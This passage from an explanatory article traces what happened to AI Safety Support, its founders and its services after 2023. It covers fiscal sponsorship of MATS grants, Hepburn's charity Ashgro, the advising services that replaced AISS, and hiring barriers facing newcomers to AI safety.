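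The SFF had also stopped funding AISS after supporting it in an earlier round, but Hepburn took this much better than losing the LTFF's support. He could see which new projects the SFF had chosen instead and thought they were "so clearly awesome" that the decision was fair. He also found reapplying to the SFF easier, because it had two rounds a year with fixed deadlines. This suggests that the long uncertainty wore him down more than rejection did.

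An earlier grant from the LTFF would have kept AISS running for longer. It might also have given Hepburn time to find a successor and spared him some of the waiting that exhausted him. By the end of July, more money could have restarted the work for a while, but he would not have stayed to raise the next round of funding.

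## What happened to the charity, the founders and the services after 2023

In June 2023, about a month before Hepburn announced the pause, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support. Hepburn could not use this money for career calls because it was for MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. The charity's own project had run out of funds, although the charity, AI Safety Support Ltd, was handling millions of dollars for other people's projects.

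### Money the charity could not spend on AISS

A fiscal sponsor counts a grant for a project it sponsors as its own revenue, but can spend the money only on that project, apart from any agreed fee. It can therefore report a large income while having almost no money for its own work.

The charity's accounts fit this pattern. According to CivicGraph, which copies figures from the Australian charity register, revenue rose from $154,000 in 2021 to $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023, presumably in Australian dollars. The charity spent nearly all of it and ended 2023 with a surplus of $30,000. A second CivicGraph entry (2026) lists $4.7 million in grants that year, including $4.6 million given abroad.

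At the end of 2023 the charity had $1.2 million in assets but only $27,000 after subtracting what it owed. Most of the difference was probably grant money that the charity still had to spend on the intended projects. Hepburn may not have been free to use all of the $27,000, which was in any case worth less than his US$25,000 salary grant from the LTFF.

AI Safety Support Ltd was still a registered charity in June 2026, according to CivicGraph. The latest accounts listed there are for 2023, so they don't show how much money the charity has handled since MATS set up its own charity.

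### The grants for MATS

Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS are the clearest example of this sponsorship. At some point its records, or those of Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants it recommends, named AI Safety Support as the recipient of each of these amounts:

| Award date | Amount (US$) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
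| November 2023 | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 programme |
| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | Programmes 6.0 and 7.0 |
| October 2024 | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars |

The Open Philanthropy grants of November 2022 and the two awards of 2023 were for different cohorts, so they can be added together. They total about US$3.5 million, or roughly A$5.3 million at the exchange rates of the time. If the charity received all of it by the end of 2023, MATS accounted for about 60% of its revenue over those two years.

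The 2024 figures are less reliable. The May grant comes from Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024), a page that Open Philanthropy later changed and retitled *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). The new version has a different recipient, a larger amount ($3,382,029) and a June award date. Both versions describe two grants for the same two programmes, so they almost certainly concern the same award.

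MATS's *Financial Transparency* supports the later version. It lists payments from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's present name, of $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 in November 2024, which add up to exactly the later total. The money therefore went to MATS Research, the independent charity that MATS had set up by then, and the $2,381,609 was probably an earlier plan for the same award.

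The October grant is harder to explain. It appears in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024), but MATS lists no payment of that size. The charity may have received it, which would mean it was still handling money for MATS more than a year after AISS paused. But Good Ventures describes the grant as following the November 2023 support and does not mention the much larger award of mid-2024, so Open Philanthropy may have decided on the extension before that award and recorded it late.

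Sources also conflict on who sponsored MATS before 2024. MATS names only the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports academic researchers, but Open Philanthropy named AI Safety Support as the grant recipient for three cohorts in that period. Both organisations seem to have been involved. Open Philanthropy made a separate grant to BERI for the fourth cohort and described the winter 2023–24 programme as a collaboration between AI Safety Support and BERI.

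BERI may have been MATS's main sponsor by the end. MATS received $1.5 million from BERI in the first half of 2024, which looks like a sponsor handing over its remaining funds. MATS lists no money from AI Safety Support. How BERI and AI Safety Support divided the work before then is unclear.

MATS has since grown far beyond anything AISS attempted. In July 2025 it received $11.8 million from Coefficient Giving in a single payment.

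### Hepburn and Ashgro

Hepburn made fiscal sponsorship his main work. He is president and chief executive of Ashgro, a US public charity that he started in 2022, before AISS paused. According to Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* (2026), a summary of the charity's tax filings, its revenue grew from $75,031 in 2022 to $2.1 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2024.

Under Ashgro's comprehensive sponsorship, a project legally becomes part of Ashgro and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*. The project can then accept money from foundations that give only to US public charities. This suits an independent researcher with a grant, or a new group of about five people that may not last long enough to justify its own charity. Ashgro can work with projects in most countries. US law bars it from supporting election candidates and limits its lobbying.

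Ashgro handles accounting, staff matters, expenses and tax. Project leaders can check their remaining funds online. Ashgro said in a job advertisement that its staff had, for example, invoiced the British government and worked out how to withhold tax from prize money. Hepburn was to interview the candidates who passed the earlier stages.

Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size and complexity. If it had charged that on all its 2024 revenue, it would have earned about $210,000 to $420,000. AISS gave its services away and had to keep asking funders to pay for them. Ashgro earns more when its clients raise more, which should suit a founder who did not want to apply for funding again. Ashgro still depends indirectly on the same donors, because its clients have to win grants from them.

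In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Ashgro is the receiving charity for these projects:

- Medronho, $564,000
- the Agent Foundations Field Network, $165,000 and $79,000 for two lines of work
- AI Safety Camp, $200,000
- the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, $140,000
- Alignment Ecosystem Development, $91,000
- Catalyze Impact, $74,000

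It was also to receive half of a $593,000 grant for the Eisenstat Research Program. These grants were recommendations from a round financed by Jaan Tallinn, and some of the money depended on other donors giving. For example, $110,000 of AI Safety Camp's $200,000 was a promise to match outside donations.

Some clients outgrow the service. The director of Timaeus, a research group, praises Hepburn's team in Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*. In the 2025 round, Timaeus had its own legal entity to receive money.

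AISS's health programme also appears to have passed through Ashgro before it ended. In its 2023 tax filing, from which Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro* reproduces descriptions, Ashgro reported subsidised sessions with someone who understood the strains of AI safety research. Participants considered the programme a success, but Ashgro did not renew it because the money had run out. The programme was probably Shay Gestal's coaching or something that grew out of it. However, Ashgro named nobody in the filing and described the sessions as treatment, which Gestal had said hers were not.

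A donation page at Ashgro also still uses the name AI Safety Support. It raises money for the Virtual AI Safety Unconference, an online event for established and aspiring researchers much like the one Linsefors ran in May 2020. The page had raised $2,345 from 26 supporters towards a goal of $10,000.

### Linsefors, AI Safety Camp and *Lots of Links*

Linsefors went back to AI Safety Camp, which she had helped to found. The camp, once a ten-day stay in Gran Canaria, is now a part-time online programme. In a funding appeal for its eleventh edition, it described its participants as up-and-coming researchers outside the main centres of the San Francisco Bay Area and London. One former participant, Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guessed that finding full-time work in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp. The camp chose this testimonial for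 its funding appeal, so it doesn't show how often participants benefit in this way.

Since Ashgro receives the camp's money, the founders' later work overlaps: Hepburn's charity does the administration for the programme that Linsefors returned to.

Linsefors also kept up *Lots of Links*, which she describes as "sporadically maintained". It was last updated on 13 December 2024, when she was asking for help with it. She still listed AISS, with the note "that's us!", and recommended Arkose, an advisory service that has since closed. The list remains useful for research agendas and older reading, which change slowly, but newcomers should check elsewhere for programmes and jobs.

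The list also contains her own opinions. She links to 80,000 Hours' job board but warns that it includes jobs at companies such as OpenAI that build more capable AI, and asks readers not to apply for those, even when the title mentions safety. She sends readers to AISafety.com for current courses and events.

### Who does AISS's work in 2026

AISafety.com has taken over much of the job of gathering scattered information. Its list of events and training programmes fills the role of the shared calendar and aisafety.training. According to *AISafety.com resources for AI safety*, the team adapted this list from a project by Alignment Ecosystem Development, one of Ashgro's clients.

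The AISafety.com team says on a draft *About us* page that it has one full-time employee, one part-time employee and more than 30 volunteers, and that it receives about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's 2025 list has no separate entry for AISafety.com, so the $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development probably paid for at least part of it. If so, the website that replaced AISS's lists is funded through Hepburn's charity.

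In January 2025 AISafety.com added a directory of people who give free advice. Robertson and Elverlin (2025), in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to*, explained that many people who wanted to work on AI safety did not know that free advice calls existed. Linsefors had noticed this in responses to AISS's 2021 survey. By 16 March 2026 the directory, *Advisors* (2026), had 19 active entries and three inactive. Many of the active advisers serve a particular group, such as civil servants, consultants or experienced professionals in Germany.

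AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation, offers the closest equivalent to Hepburn's career calls. Its advisers hold 30-minute "Navigation Calls" with newcomers, point them to resources and help them make contacts. The organisation asks each volunteer to take one to four calls a week and to give at least three hours a week for six months, according to its recruitment notice, *Peer Advisor at AI Safety Quest*. Two busy volunteers could therefore speak to more people than Hepburn, who used to meet two new people a week. But a volunteer who leaves after six months may not have built up the contacts that made Hepburn's introductions useful.

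80,000 Hours is larger and more selective. Its *Personalised career advice* tells new visitors to start with an AI adviser, which is available immediately and takes unlimited questions. Anyone who wants to speak to a person must then apply, and usually gets an answer within two weeks. Staff screen applicants with the help of an automated system they developed from more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand. When they are highly confident that the system agrees with their own judgement, its decision can stand without further human review.

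AISS had taken the opposite approach, described in CivicGraph's profile as "helping instead of vetting". Applicants whom 80,000 Hours turns down can still get a call from AI Safety Quest, but open access now depends more on volunteers.

The other services have only partial replacements. MATS provides mentors, as AISS tried to do in a 2020 experiment, but only to people accepted onto its competitive programme. Magnify Mentoring, also in the directory, matches mentors with people from under-represented backgrounds. The AI Alignment Slack was still running when Linsefors last updated her list, and its members posted job openings there. The closest service in the directory to Gestal's health coaching is Sync Coaching, where a trained counsellor works on personal effectiveness and team relations, a narrower range than Gestal's.

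Arkose came closer than any of these to repeating AISS's history. It offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals who might move into technical AI safety research, and found many of them by emailing people who had published at leading conferences. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 people. In its closing notice, Arkose reported that 78% of those who gave feedback said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so this was about 126 people, or roughly 40% of everyone who had a call. Some of those who gave no feedback may also have found the call useful.

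Arkose closed for lack of funding, most likely in the summer of 2025. Its figures run to June of that year, and by March 2026 the AISafety.com directory listed it as inactive. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones, and got very little feedback, often none. Its team could only guess at the reasons, as Hepburn had had to guess what a funder thought two years earlier. One of the team's guesses was that funders feared clumsy outreach might put senior researchers off the subject. The team shut the service down rather than redesign it without knowing what funders objected to.

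### What holds newcomers back now

In 2021, the survey respondents often lacked money, or did not know what to work on or what help was available. By 2026, newcomers could find courses, programmes and advisers on one website, but getting an organisation to take them on was harder.

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. They reported a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Even with enough money, an organisation can take on only as many juniors as its senior staff can guide, so it looks for people who need little supervision. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which draws on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, similarly found that they most wanted people who could "hit the ground running".

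According to Teichman, an applicant's best evidence is having worked directly with someone the employer trusts. That makes programmes such as MATS an important route into jobs, since a mentor can watch a participant for months and then vouch for them. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, and the report summarises impressions without counts of how many people said what. But BlueDot's interviews support the basic point about supervision.

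AI has made the problem worse for juniors. Teichman's interviewees found that senior engineers could spot and correct badly designed code from an AI agent, while junior engineers often accepted it. The interviewees expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years. AI agents have improved a lot since those interviews, so demand may fall sooner.

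Professionals with experience in other fields also struggle to get jobs in AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to move into the field and seven with leaders and recruiters already in it. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet some posts stayed empty for months because employers preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

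Most of these candidates had come forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so people with frustrating experiences may be over-represented. Recruiters' experiences were also mixed. Some saw many strong applicants, while others found that people with impressive CVs did poorly when given actual work.

In 2020 AISS offered a map of the field, which can't create more supervisors or jobs. Hepburn's introductions might still help, because employers rely heavily on people they know. His complaint about feedback also still applies, since seven of the interviewees wanted organisations to tell rejected candidates more about why they had failed. Many candidates could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time.
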